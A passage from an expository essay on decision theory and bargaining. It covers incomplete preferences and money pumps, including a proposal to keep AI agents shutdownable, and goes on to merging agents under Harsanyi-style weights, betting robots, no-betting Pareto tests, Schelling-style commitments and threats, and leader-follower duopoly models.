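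Suppose an agent has swapped A for B and can now swap B for A−. It has a preferential gap between B and A−, meaning that it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. It keeps B because it gave up A, which it prefers to A−. The agent considers past options only when its preferences don't settle the choice, so it never has to choose against its preferences.

Petersen calls an agent *invulnerable* if nobody can force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain of its own accord. The theorems assume only that the agent has no cycle of "at least as good as" judgements in which one option is strictly better than the next, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity. When the agent knows what will follow from each choice, the rule guarantees invulnerability even if the agent makes a new plan at every step, and its later plans never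 conflict with its earlier ones.

The same holds under uncertainty if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This condition fails, for example, if someone predicts the agent's plan and acts on the prediction. An agent that also predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them doesn't need the condition, but it still needs the tie-breaking step. Petersen shows that working backwards without that step can lead to a dominated result.

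Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs when the agent has taken every possibility into account. A mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. Anyone watching can then predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it prefers hay, and it might just as well have gone towards the water. Petersen acknowledges that this part of the case is a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

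The theorems concern agents that face choices they had never considered. If an agent turns down A+ for B and is then unexpectedly offered A for B, it has to refuse, since it could have had A+. It would normally have a gap between A and B, but here it behaves as though it preferred B, so some trammelling has occurred. Petersen shows that trammelling is limited. When options are sorted into classes so that the agent can compare any two in the same class and no two in different classes, it can always choose arbitrarily among the best options of the different classes, however many unforeseen choices it faces. If every version of A is in one class and every version of B in another, the agent can always choose either the best A or the best B. If no new options appear, no trammelling occurs.

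With two classes, the guarantee may protect only a single pair. The proof also leaves out chance events and assumes that the options can be sorted into such classes. John and David's pizzas can't be sorted this way, because both men can compare sausage with everything, but together they can't compare pepperoni with anchovy. The result suits Thornley's proposal better, since the classes there are the different shutdown times.

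Wentworth objected that Petersen's argument only moves the trammelling to the start, when the agent picks a plan, and that the agent from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He said it makes little difference to someone predicting the agent's behavior whether the agent had to choose that plan or just happened to. Petersen answered that it does make a difference, because an agent that picks B from A, A+ and B today may pick A+ from the same three tomorrow, which an agent with a strict preference for B would never do. And as long as several plans are acceptable at the outset, the agent has no motive to make one of them more likely than another.

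Petersen's answer is the one that bears on whether the agent would gain by completing its preferences. But Wentworth's complaint has some force where people rely on a gap to keep an agent from steering. In the money pump with A, A+ and B, an agent following either rule always trades A for B at the first step, even though it has a gap between them, because B can lead to A+. Petersen accepts that a gap doesn't by itself make an agent safe to shut down, and that Thornley's proposal needs further conditions.

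### Sticking to a plan

Under these rules, the agent takes account of options that are no longer available. Philosophers call the general practice of making a plan and carrying it out, even when a later step looks unattractive, resolute choice. In the 2025 paper, which he last revised in July 2026, Thornley relies on resolute choice to argue that agents can keep the gaps in their preferences without being vulnerable to money pumps.

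Gustafsson thinks this defence fails, and he has a money pump designed for agents that don't use it. The agent faces up to four choices in turn. A−− is slightly worse than A−.

| Step | Stop and take | Or |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | go on to step 2 |
| 2 | A−− | go on to step 3 |
| 3 | B | go on to step 4 |
| 4 | A | take B− |

The agent can get A for free by going on three times and then choosing A at step 4. But a cautious agent that works backwards won't do this. At step 4 it has a gap between A and B−, so it might take either. Going on at step 3 could therefore leave it with B− and can't lead to anything it prefers to B, so at step 3 it would take B. Step 2 is then a choice between A−− and B, and because it has a gap between these too, it might take A−−. To avoid that risk, it stops at step 1 and takes A−. Caution is the natural protection against the simpler money pumps, but here it leads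 the agent to take A− when it could have had A.

A resolute agent plans to end up with A, goes on three times, and takes A at step 4. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer B− to A. An agent with circular preferences, by contrast, will sometimes have to take an option it likes less to stick to its plan. Gustafsson accepts that resolute choice would defeat his argument if rationality required it. But he holds that what it is rational to choose depends only on what the agent can still get. At the outset, the agent had a reason to avoid plans that end in B−, because it could get B instead. At step 4, it can no longer get B, so it no longer has that reason. Taking B− might show that not stopping at step 3 was a mistake, but that mistake is now in the past.

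Thornley doesn't try to refute this. He wants to know what kinds of agents people can build, and an agent can make a plan and stick to it, so whether resolute choice is rational in Gustafsson's sense matters little to him. His answer is a good one when measured against the default. An agent that keeps to its plans gets A whether or not it completes its preferences, so it gains nothing here by completing them. An agent that can't keep to its plans might gain by completing its preferences, but it could gain as much by learning to keep to its plans, which would leave the gaps in its preferences as they are. Resolute choice is itself a mild form of precommitment, since in these cases it binds the agent only where the agent has no preference to override.

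### Nothing to protect the gap

Wentworth noticed that in Thornley's examples the agent never wants to keep its preferences incomplete. At best, it doesn't mind either way. Thornley concedes the point and calls it a serious limitation. Agents usually have a reason to protect the preferences they have. An agent that prefers x to y will resist coming to prefer y, because it would then choose y where it now wants x. An agent with a gap between x and y has no such reason. If it comes to prefer x, it will choose x, which by its present preferences is no worse than choosing y, so it has no reason to give anything up to bring about the change or prevent it.

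Thornley has mentioned two possible remedies. One is an argument by the philosopher Tim L. Williamson that when an agent closes one gap in its preferences, this often leads it to make choices between other options that look bad by its current preferences, which would give it a reason to keep the gap. The short version of this argument did not convince Thornley. The other is to train agents to value their present pattern of preferences for its own sake, but Thornley wouldn't want to depend on that. His case for resolute choice doesn't help, because it shows only that money pumps give the agent no reason to close its gaps.

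Even a small payment might be enough to close a gap in an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose between A and B, and someone offers it a dollar to choose A 99 times in 100 instead. The agent gets the dollar whichever option it ends up with. By Thornley's assumption about the ice cream wheel, the agent should accept, because it doesn't care about the odds and both A and B are better with a dollar added. Anyone with a stake in A can therefore nearly remove the gap for a dollar, and the agent is better off by its original preferences.

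## Merging into a single decision-maker, with shared and with different beliefs

Under the contract in the pizza example, John and David keep their own preferences and give up some of their vetoes. Parties can go further and hand all their later choices to a single decision-maker, such as a joint company, a federal government or a machine, with instructions on how much weight to give each party. If the parties share beliefs, a theorem from the 1950s shows what form efficient instructions take, but it doesn't show that merging will leave them all better off.

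### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, considered a group whose members all rank lotteries by expected utility. He assumed that the group ranks lotteries by expected utility too, and that it is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. As Mongin (1994) states the result, the group's utility function must then be

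U = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

where the a's are fixed weights and b is a constant that affects no choices. If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, none of the weights has to be negative.

Since the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility can depend only on theirs. Tossing a coin between two lotteries averages each member's expected utility, and also the group's. The group's utility is therefore a function of its members' utilities that preserves averages, so it must be a weighted sum of them plus a constant.

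A similar argument covers two parties choosing a joint policy, meaning a complete plan for what their decision-maker will do in every situation. Each available policy gives the parties a pair of expected utilities, which we can plot as a point. Because the parties can randomise between policies, the points fill a region with no dents. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both parties. Such a policy lies on the upper-right edge of the region, and we can draw a straight line through it that leaves the whole region on one side. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, with weights given by the slope of its line. Unlike the joint ranking of toppings from the pizza contract, such a sum also ranks gambles.

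But parties deciding whether to merge need a policy that beats their default, and many weighted sums don't provide one. Suppose a merged agent chooses David and John's pizzas on the evening with the 0.4 and 0.6 chances, giving David a weight of 1 and John a weight of w. Mushroom scores w, anchovy 10, and pepperoni 1 + 2w.

| Weight on John | Trades the merged agent accepts | John's gain over the veto rule | David's gain |
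|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4.5 | Mushroom to anchovy | −0.4 | +4 |
| Between 4.5 and 10 | Both | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Above 10 | Anchovy to pepperoni | +1.2 | −5.4 |

Every row is Pareto optimal, but in every row one of the men would have done better to keep his veto. At a weight of exactly 4.5, anchovy and pepperoni both score 10, so the agent is indifferent between them. Both men gain only if a suitable lottery breaks this tie, and they have to write that lottery into the merger because the weights don't determine it.

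They also cannot avoid the problem by insisting on equal weights, because their utilities have no common scale. Doubling all of John's utilities, for example, would cut the critical weight to 2.25.

### Compromise instead of a contest

Merging looks most attractive when the alternative is a winner-take-all fight. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a race to control the first artificial general intelligence between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering in those ecosystems even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each expects 50. But the welfarists could agree to start with the animals that matter least to the ecologists, such as insects, and to keep some of every species. If each side values this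 compromise at 60, both gain 10 by agreeing to it.

Part of the gain from merging can come from risk aversion. Suppose two parties can either contest 100 units of a resource, each with an even chance of winning it all, or take 50 each. If a party's utility is the square root of what it controls, the contest gives it an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5, and the split gives it √50 ≈ 7.07. If utility equals the amount controlled, both options give 50. Tomasik notes that risk-neutral parties with entirely incompatible goals gain nothing by compromising.

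They do gain if fighting destroys part of the prize, or if they value its parts differently. Suppose there are 50 planets and 50 stars. The first party values a planet at 1.5 and a star at 0.5, and the second has the reverse values. Each expects 50 from a winner-takes-all contest but gets 75 if the first takes the planets and the second takes the stars.

The shape of the utilities also determines how wide a range of weights benefits both parties. With weights of 1 and w, a merged agent serving the two square-root parties gives the first party 100/(1 + w²) units and the second the rest. Each party needs 25 units to do as well as in the contest, so any w between about 0.58 and 1.73 leaves both better off. With linear utilities, the agent gives everything to the party with the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent among all divisions. The pizza contract resembles this linear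 case, because the agent has only a few toppings to choose from.

The weights also have to reflect each side's strength. In one of Tomasik's illustrations, a compromise worth W to the welfarists can be worth up to 100 − W²/100 to the ecologists. Equal weights give the welfarists 50 and the ecologists 75. If the sides are evenly matched, the welfarists gain nothing, because they would expect 50 from fighting. If the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning, they expect 80 from fighting and will refuse the compromise. For that case Tomasik applies Nash's bargaining solution, which gives the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88. To reach that outcome, a merged agent would need to give the ecologists about one and a half times the welfarists' weight. Tomasik accepts that such bargains favour the powerful and sees no way to avoid this.

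The economist Robin Hanson claimed that every side can expect more from compromise than from all-out conflict. An objection published on Econlib (2009) is that some parties may have a comparative advantage in conflict. That gives a strong party good reason to reject equal shares, but a larger share may still satisfy it.

Compromise is harder when a party's utility rises faster than its resources. If utility is the square of the amount controlled, an even chance of 100 units has an expected utility of 5,000, while a sure 50 units gives only 2,500. Tomasik describes such agents as preferring not to compromise. Two of them would do better to toss a coin for everything and avoid the losses from fighting, although the loser would then be tempted to fight.

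Overconfidence is a more common obstacle. If two parties with square-root utility each think they have a 70 percent chance of winning, the contest is worth 7 to each, the same as receiving 49 units for certain. An even split of 50 units each still works, but only just. At 71 percent, each wants more than half. Parties with linear utility have no such margin. If their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 1, no division satisfies both unless fighting itself causes losses.

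### When the parties disagree about the odds

The pizza contract is just as sensitive to disagreement. Suppose John still assigns probability 0.6 to holding anchovy and being offered pepperoni, but David assigns it 0.9. If John waives his veto with probability p and David with probability q, David expects to gain p − 8.1q, so he will sign only if q is less than about an eighth of p. John will sign only if q is more than a third of p, so no pair of probabilities suits both. With these beliefs the veto rule is itself Pareto optimal, so a merged agent that only chooses pizzas can't improve on it for both men.

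In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell suggest bets or insurance might rescue the deal. Suppose each man also values a dollar at one unit. John could promise David $10 if the pepperoni offer comes, in return for $40 if the anchovy offer comes. By his own odds, John expects to gain 0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 10 = 10. David expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, which more than covers the 4.4 he now expects to lose under the contract in which he waives with probability 2/3. He would accept the two together, but he would rather have the bet alone, so the bet only compensates him for the waiver without making it worthwhile.

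A simple sale works better. David could pay John $5 whenever John lets a mushroom pizza become an anchovy one. John gives up 1 unit of pizza for $5, and David gets 10 units for that $5. Both come out ahead each time, so they don't need to agree on how often it will happen.

Where no such sale is available, Harsanyi's theorem offers little help, because it assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, proved an impossibility result for groups that combine their members' beliefs and values separately. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes a related impossibility. Suppose a group must have its own utility function and probabilities, and must prefer whatever all its members prefer. If the members differ in both tastes and beliefs, then under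 fairly mild conditions the group has to copy either its utilities or its probabilities from a single member. If the group must also be indifferent whenever all its members are, and side with any member who has a preference when the rest are indifferent, it cannot meet all these requirements even by copying.

### A decision-maker that settles bets

A merged agent can avoid this result if it doesn't have to keep its values separate from its beliefs. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) works out what such an agent has to do, building on a derivation in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017). The motivating example is two companies or states that build a machine to act for both.

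In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. Each knows what the other believes. If the robot splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

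No fixed weights lead a robot to follow this second policy. If neither party has more than twice the other's weight, the robot splits the cake whatever it sees. If one of them does, that party gets all of it whatever the robot sees. Desai and colleagues proved that a policy is Pareto optimal only if, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, the agent always chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

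Here P₁ is the probability, under party 1's beliefs, of everything the agent has observed so far, given its past actions. E₁ is party 1's expected utility from the action under the same beliefs. P₂ and E₂ are defined the same way for party 2. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, Alice's weight is nine times Bob's once the agent sees that the cake is red. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting it scores 20.

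The proof models the agent as unsure which of two worlds it is in. In Alice's world, her beliefs are correct and only her utilities count, and likewise for Bob in his. The starting weights are the agent's initial odds on the two worlds, and maximising expected utility under this uncertainty is the same as maximising the weighted sum. A Bayesian agent will then shift its odds toward the world in which its observations were more likely. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the odds never change, so the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's result.

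Desai and colleagues tested such an agent in a small grid game. One party believed that every move succeeds and wanted the agent to reach goal 1. The other believed that one move in five slips and wanted it to reach goal 2. In a world without slips, the agent set off toward goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the first party's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight moves that weight had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned toward goal 1. In a world with slips, the first move slipped. The first party had considered that impossible, so its weight fell to zero permanently. Dogmatic beliefs are therefore very risky for anyone who enters such a merger.

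When the agent turned toward goal 1, the utility that the second party could still expect also fell sharply, and the paper warns that a losing party may be tempted to end the cooperation. Alice has the same temptation if the cake looks green, since the robot will then give her nothing and an even split would give her 20. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), an earlier paper on the same result, suggests that negotiations might go better if the parties made these implicit bets explicit, provided they remain willing to honour the contract after the bets are settled. As with the pizza lottery, the ex ante gain depends on enforcing the contract.

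Economists had studied an easier form of the same problem. Wilson (1968), in *The theory of syndicates*, studied groups that make a joint decision under uncertainty and share the proceeds, as investment partners do. He asked when such a group acts like one person with a single utility function and a single set of beliefs.

Suppose two partners are equally averse to risk, each with utility −e^(−x/100,000) for x dollars. One thinks their venture has an 0.8 chance of success and the other thinks 0.5. If they have equal weights, the efficient arrangement gives each half of whatever the venture earns, plus a side bet. The optimist receives about $23,500 from the pessimist if the venture succeeds and pays about $45,800 if it fails. The partnership can then make its investment decisions like a single investor who has twice the risk tolerance of either partner and puts the chance of success at 2/3.

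The partners' relative weights shift with the outcome here too, but they can account for the shift by dividing the cash differently, so their choice of investments doesn't have to favour whoever predicted better. The robot has no cash, so it has to reward the winner with cake. In this partnership, each partner's share rises in a straight line with the earnings, but that isn't true of every partnership. Wilson tied his main result to such linear sharing. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) later corrected Wilson's result, showing that when beliefs differ, linear sharing is sufficient but not necessary for a group to act as one person.

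### Whether gains from betting count

Alice and Bob both prefer the robot that bets to the robot that splits the cake, but like the two overconfident gentlemen who agree to a duel, they agree only because their beliefs differ. Alice needs the chance of red to be at least 2/3 to do as well as with half a cake, and Bob needs it to be at most 1/3, so under any shared belief at least one of them would expect to do worse with the bet.

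Mongin calls this kind of agreement, in which people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it, *spurious unanimity*. He imagines a poor, traditional country whose people could have a bridge to a richer and faster-changing neighbour. Some want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to end it. The rest treasure it and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone therefore wants the bridge, which an international organisation has offered to build. Mongin argues that the organisation can't base its case for the bridge on this agreement, because an outside observer needs reasons for a judgement, and bare preferences aren't reasons. If the observer may use only the people's own reasons, and these conflict, they can't settle the matter. The observer is free to support the bridge on other grounds, or to oppose it.

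This argument is persuasive about what an outsider should conclude, but it is less troubling for the parties. Alice wants the bet because she expects to win the cake, and she doesn't need to think Bob's reasons are any good. Mongin also extends the objection to cases without uncertainty. If everyone knows that the bridge will bring convenience and end the old way of life, some may support it because they want the convenience, even though they regret losing the old way of life, while others may dislike the convenience but want the old way of life to end. Extended this far, the objection seems to count against any bargain in which people with opposed tastes each accept something they dislike to get what they want, including many useful compromises.

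Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, draw the line more narrowly. They compare a swap of fruit between someone who prefers apples and someone who prefers bananas with a bet on the price of oil between two people who put the chance of a high price at 2/3 and 1/3. The two trades are mathematically identical. But tastes can't be mistaken, whereas at least one of the bettors must have the wrong probability. They propose that a change should count as an improvement only if

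- everyone whom it affects prefers it by their own beliefs, and
- there is at least one belief that, if they all held it, would make them all prefer it.

The shared belief need not be one that anybody holds. This is meant to let people who disagree share risks. In one example, a computer scientist is 90 percent sure that her start-up will succeed but doesn't want to risk her own money. An investor who puts the chance at only 30 percent agrees to supply $1 million for half of a $10 million profit. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because the investor would expect to gain at any chance of success above 1/6.

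John and David's waivers can pass this test even when the men disagree. Suppose John assigns the pepperoni offer a probability of 0.6 and David assigns it 0.3. If both waive for certain, John expects to gain 0.8 and David expects to gain 4.3. Both would also expect to gain if they shared any probability between 1/3 and 10/19. Gilboa and colleagues also mention a stricter test, which requires each party to gain under the other's beliefs as well as its own. The waivers fail it because John would lose 0.1 under David's beliefs and David would lose 1.4 under John's.

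| Deal, compared with no deal | Both gain by their own beliefs | Both gain by some shared belief | Both gain by either party's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot awards the cake by colour instead of splitting it | Yes | No | No |
| John and David both waive, with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| David pays John $5 for each waiver | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The no-betting test is closely connected to Harsanyi's weights. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the affected parties, the weighted sum of their utilities rises in at least one state of the world. The cake bet fails with equal weights, because the pair averages 15 if one of them gets the whole cake, whatever the colour, and 20 if each gets half. A regulator who knows the parties' utilities can therefore run this part of the test without knowing what they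 believe.

One reply is that people should be as free to act on their own beliefs as on their own tastes. Gilboa and colleagues don't share this view. They acknowledge that others might, but think it doesn't apply to a pension fund that bets with other people's money. They also accept that their distinction disappears for anyone who regards probabilities as only a way of describing choices.

A more technical difficulty is that the test depends on which possibilities the analyst includes. If we add an outcome that both parties consider impossible, but in which the deal would make them both extremely happy, then a hypothetical shared belief in that outcome would support almost any bet. The stricter test avoids this, but it also rules out some sensible ways of sharing risk. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that even the original criterion may be too narrow for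 people who don't assign exact probabilities to events.

The parties have their own reason to hesitate, because the other side's willingness to bet is evidence. Mongin gives an example in which two people each draw a ball, with replacement, from an urn that contains very few white ones. Say that one ball in a hundred is white and both people draw white. Each thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the number of white balls drawn is even. Once they compare notes, both know that it is two. An agent that acted on their original, unanimous opinion would be making a mistake that one conversation could have prevented. Tomasik hopes that very rational agents will settle most factual disagreements this way. Alice and Bob already know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so more talk may not help them, but parties in general should pool what they know before they write a bet into a merger.

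Whether a bet is an improvement also depends on what it replaces. An obituary of Mongin, *Philippe Mongin*, illustrates spurious unanimity with two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. For parties like these, the default is already a bet. Suppose that Alice and Bob would otherwise fight over the cake, that each is 90 percent sure of winning, and that injuries from the fight would reduce each one's utility by 3 units. Each expects 0.9 × 30 − 3 = 24 from fighting, so both turn down an even split worth 20. But both accept the robot that awards the cake by colour, which they each value at 27. This time their choice is also better under a shared belief. If red and green are equally likely, and each would win the fight half the time, the robot's policy is worth 15 to each and the fight is worth 12.

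## One party binds itself first

A contract or a merger needs every party's consent, which is the main reason to expect everyone to gain from it. But one party can make a commitment without anyone else's consent. That party expects to gain, while the others have to respond to whatever it has done. Whether they gain too depends largely on which of their options the commitment affects.

### How having fewer options can help

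An extra option can hurt a rational agent that deals with others, because they act on what they expect it to do. If the agent were deciding alone, it could ignore the option and be no worse off. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000. Suppose the seller would accept as little as $15,000 if there were no other way to sell. Both would prefer any price in between to no sale, and each knows that the other would give way if pushed hard enough, so the situation alone doesn't determine the price.

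The buyer now makes an enforceable bet with a third party and shows it to the seller. The buyer forfeits $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Paying even $16,001 would then cost the buyer $21,001, which is more than the house is worth to them. The seller accepts $16,000 because the alternative is no sale.

If the two would otherwise have settled on $18,000, the bet moves $2,000 from the seller to the buyer. If they would otherwise have haggled until the sale fell through, the bet leaves the buyer $4,000 better off and the seller $1,000. As with the coin toss in Chicken, whether the bet is a Pareto improvement depends on what would have happened without it.

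The bet works only if the seller can't make a deal with the third party. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so it would gladly cancel the bet for a small payment from the seller. Schelling therefore looks for commitments that are harder to undo, which strengthen negotiators by reducing their authority to make concessions. Union leaders who expect an offer of $1.60 can persuade their members that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for much less than $2, so that the leaders would lose their posts if they accepted such a settlement. A government can send its negotiators abroad bound by a law that the legislature won't meet in time to change.

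Much of the game theory of the 1950s assumed such problems away by letting players make any binding agreement. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits Schelling with showing later theorists that they had to ask who can commit, when, and what the others know about it.

### Promises and threats

The buyer's bet fixes what the buyer will do whatever the seller says. Other commitments fix how a party will respond to someone else's choice, and Schelling divides these into promises and threats. A promise binds a party not to take advantage of the other's cooperation. A threat binds it to respond to the other's refusal to comply by doing something that would hurt them both and that it would rather not do.

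Textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of a corporation. Schelling points out that this is a privilege because nobody would lend to a company they couldn't take to court.

Suppose an investor has $10 and can hand it to a founder, who will turn it into $30. The founder can then return part of the money or keep it all. If nothing binds the founder, the investor expects to get nothing back and so keeps the $10. Suppose the founder can also spend $1 to do $6 of damage to the investor's property.

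| What the founder commits to | What the investor does | Investor ends with | Founder ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Keeps the $10 | $10 | $0 |
| Returning $15 if the investor invests | Invests | $15 | $15 |
| Doing the damage unless the investor pays $5 | Pays | $5 | $5 |
| Returning $5 if the investor invests, and doing the damage otherwise | Invests | $5 | $25 |

The promise makes both of them better off. It can't hurt the investor, who can still keep the $10, because it changes only what happens after a choice the investor wasn't going to make. In general, a commitment can't hurt the other party if they understand it and it doesn't change the response to their default choice. But the investor may not gain much, since the founder needs to return only slightly more than $10.

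The threat in the third row leaves the two parties' total at $10 but gives the founder half of it. It changes the founder's response to the investor's default choice, so that keeping the money would leave the investor with only $4. The investor could already have paid the founder $5 but preferred not to, so paying now must leave the investor worse off than without the threat. The same is true of any threat that doesn't change how the threatening party responds to compliance.

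The last row combines the threat and the promise, and neither would work alone. The investor would keep the $10 rather than invest it for a return of $5 if there were no threat, and would suffer the damage rather than invest and get nothing back if there were no promise. Schelling describes a game with this structure, in which a player has to commit to both at once. Together, the two commitments raise the total from $10 to $30, but the investor ends up $5 worse off than under the default. A commitment can therefore make the parties much richer as a group without being a Pareto improvement.

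Some statements that sound like threats are what *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) calls warnings, which are statements of what the speaker would want to do anyway. A landowner who threatens to call the police on a trespasser is usually giving a warning, since the landowner would have good reason to call, while one who threatens to shoot is usually making a real threat. A true warning that changes someone's mind benefits both sides, because it prevents an outcome that neither wants.

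Failing the Pareto test doesn't make a threat wrong, either. A threat that deters a burglar leaves the burglar worse off than if the burglary had gone ahead undisturbed, but few people would object to the threat for that reason.

Schelling rejected the argument, made by some earlier game theorists, that a threat is plausible only if carrying it out would hurt the target more than the person making it. If the investor believes that the founder is bound to do the damage, the investor will pay whether the damage would cost the founder $1 or $60. The outcome depends only on whether the investor believes the threat and which outcome the investor then prefers, so nobody has to compare how much each person would be hurt.

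The cost does affect how strong the commitment has to be. If the founder posts a bond, it must exceed $15 to back the promise to return $15, but only $1 to back the threat. Other numbers would give a different ratio, but nothing ensures that helpful commitments will be the easier ones to make. In one of Schelling's games, a penalty below 3 helps neither player, and a penalty above 4 lets whoever threatens first win. A penalty between 3 and 4 is enough for only one player, and the other loses because they can't impose a large enough penalty on themselves.

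*Credible Commitments*, a lecture text on deterrence, notes another difference: whoever makes a promise pays when it works, while whoever makes a threat pays when it fails. The founder pays $15 if the promise works but nothing if the threat works. If the investor ignores the threat with probability m, the founder's expected gain is 5(1 − m) − m, which is positive whenever m is below 5/6. The founder may therefore be willing to make a threat that will probably fail, even though each failure causes $7 in damage and costs.

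Schelling suggests dividing a promise into small pieces when no court or bond is available to secure it. For example, if two people have each agreed to give the Red Cross a million dollars provided the other does too, they can take turns giving small amounts, so that neither risks more than one instalment. This helps less if both know which instalment will be the last. Neither has a selfish reason to pay that one, and if both see this in advance, the instalment before it is in doubt too.

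### Competing on quantity and on price

A party can also commit unconditionally, by acting first in a way that it can't reverse. The outcome for the party that moves second can differ greatly, as two standard models of a duopoly, a market with two sellers, show.

In the first, the firms choose how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Production costs nothing. If firm 1 produces q₁ and firm 2 produces q₂, firm 2's profit is

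q₂ × (12 − q₁ − q₂)

which is highest when q₂ = 6 − q₁/2. If both choose at the same time, each has to be making its best reply to the other. This happens when both produce 4 units, and the price is then 4 and each earns 16. Economists call this the Cournot outcome.

Suppose firm 1 builds a plant that commits it to a certain output, and firm 2 sees the plant before choosing its own. Firm 1 knows that each extra unit it makes will lead firm 2 to make half a unit less. Its profit is therefore q₁ × (6 − q₁/2), which is highest at 6 units. Firm 2 then makes 3 units and the price falls to 3, so firm 1 earns 18 and firm 2 earns 9. This is called the Stackelberg outcome, after the economist who described it in 1934. It requires firm 1's commitment to be binding. If firm 1 could secretly change its output after firm 2 had settled on 3 units, it would cut back to 4.5 and earn 20.25. If firm 2 foresaw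 this, it wouldn't settle on 3.

In the second model, the firms sell similar but not identical products and choose their prices. Each firm's sales are 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, again with no costs. Firm 2's best reply to firm 1's price, p₁, is 3 + p₁/4. If both choose at once, each charges 4 and earns 32. If firm 1 commits first, its profit is p₁ × (15 − 1.75p₁), so it charges about 4.29 and firm 2 responds with about 4.07.

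| | Each firm, choosing at once | First mover | Second mover | Each firm under the best equal contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 16 | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| Prices | 32 | 32.14 | 33.15 | 36 |

When the first firm commits to a quantity, it gains 2 and the second firm loses 7. When it commits to a price, both firms gain, but they get only about a sixth of what they could gain by fixing both prices in a contract. Their customers have the opposite interest, because the quantity commitment lowers the price they pay and the price commitment raises it.

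The difference lies in how the second firm responds. Outputs here are *strategic substitutes*, meaning that when one firm produces more, the other's best reply is to produce less. Prices are *strategic complements*, because a firm's best reply to a rival's price increase is to raise its own price. The economists Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer introduced both terms in 1985.

A firm that commits first wants to move its rival's choice in the direction that benefits the firm. If the two firms' choices are strategic complements, it does this by moving its own choice in the same direction. Because the firms are in the same position, this move also benefits the rival. If the choices are strategic substitutes, the firm has to move its own choice in the opposite direction, which hurts the rival. For example, a price leader raises its price to get its rival to charge more, while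 a quantity leader increases its output to get its rival to produce less.

The second firm gains more from the price commitment because it can still choose its best price. The first firm is committed to a price of 4.29, although it would prefer to charge 4.02 given its rival's price. The second firm charges slightly less and sells 8.14 units, while the first sells 7.5.

### What leaders and followers can count on

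These two patterns are more general than the examples. Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, compares what a player gets by leading (committing first), by following, and by choosing at the same time as the other. The theorem has three conditions:

- The game is symmetric, so the players would face the same choices and payoffs if they swapped places.
- It has a unique symmetric Nash equilibrium.
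- As the opponent's choice rises, the payoff to a player who always makes the best reply either always rises or always falls.

The follower then gets either more than the leader or less than it would get if both chose at once. When the firms set prices, the follower gets 33.15 and the leader gets 32.14. When they set quantities, the follower gets 9, compared with 16 from simultaneous play. Because the game is symmetric, the leader's and follower's payoffs can be treated as one firm's payoffs in two roles, so comparing them doesn't require comparing utility between firms.

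When a commitment in such a game helps both players, each would therefore rather the other made it. In an earlier version of the same paper, von Stengel (2003) suggests that this makes it hard for the players to settle who goes first, since either both want to lead or both want to follow. In the price game, each firm would gain 0.14 by leading and 1.15 by following, so each may wait for the other, and if both wait, neither gains. In the quantity game, both want to lead, and if both commit to 6 units, the price falls to zero.

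The founder and the investor have different roles, which affects how the gains are divided. If the founder commits to returning $11, both gain, but the founder gains $19 and the investor gains $1.

The leader has a stronger guarantee when it can commit to a mixed strategy, such as inspecting a factory on a randomly chosen fifth of all days. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that in generic two-player games, meaning those without exact coincidences among the payoffs, such a leader gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The same holds for correlated equilibria, in which the players follow signals from a device such as a traffic light.

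The leader can commit to the strategy it would use in its favourite equilibrium. If several replies are equally good for the follower, at least one of them gives the leader as much as the equilibrium does. In a generic game, the leader can then make the follower strictly prefer that reply by adjusting its own probabilities very slightly, which barely lowers the leader's payoff.

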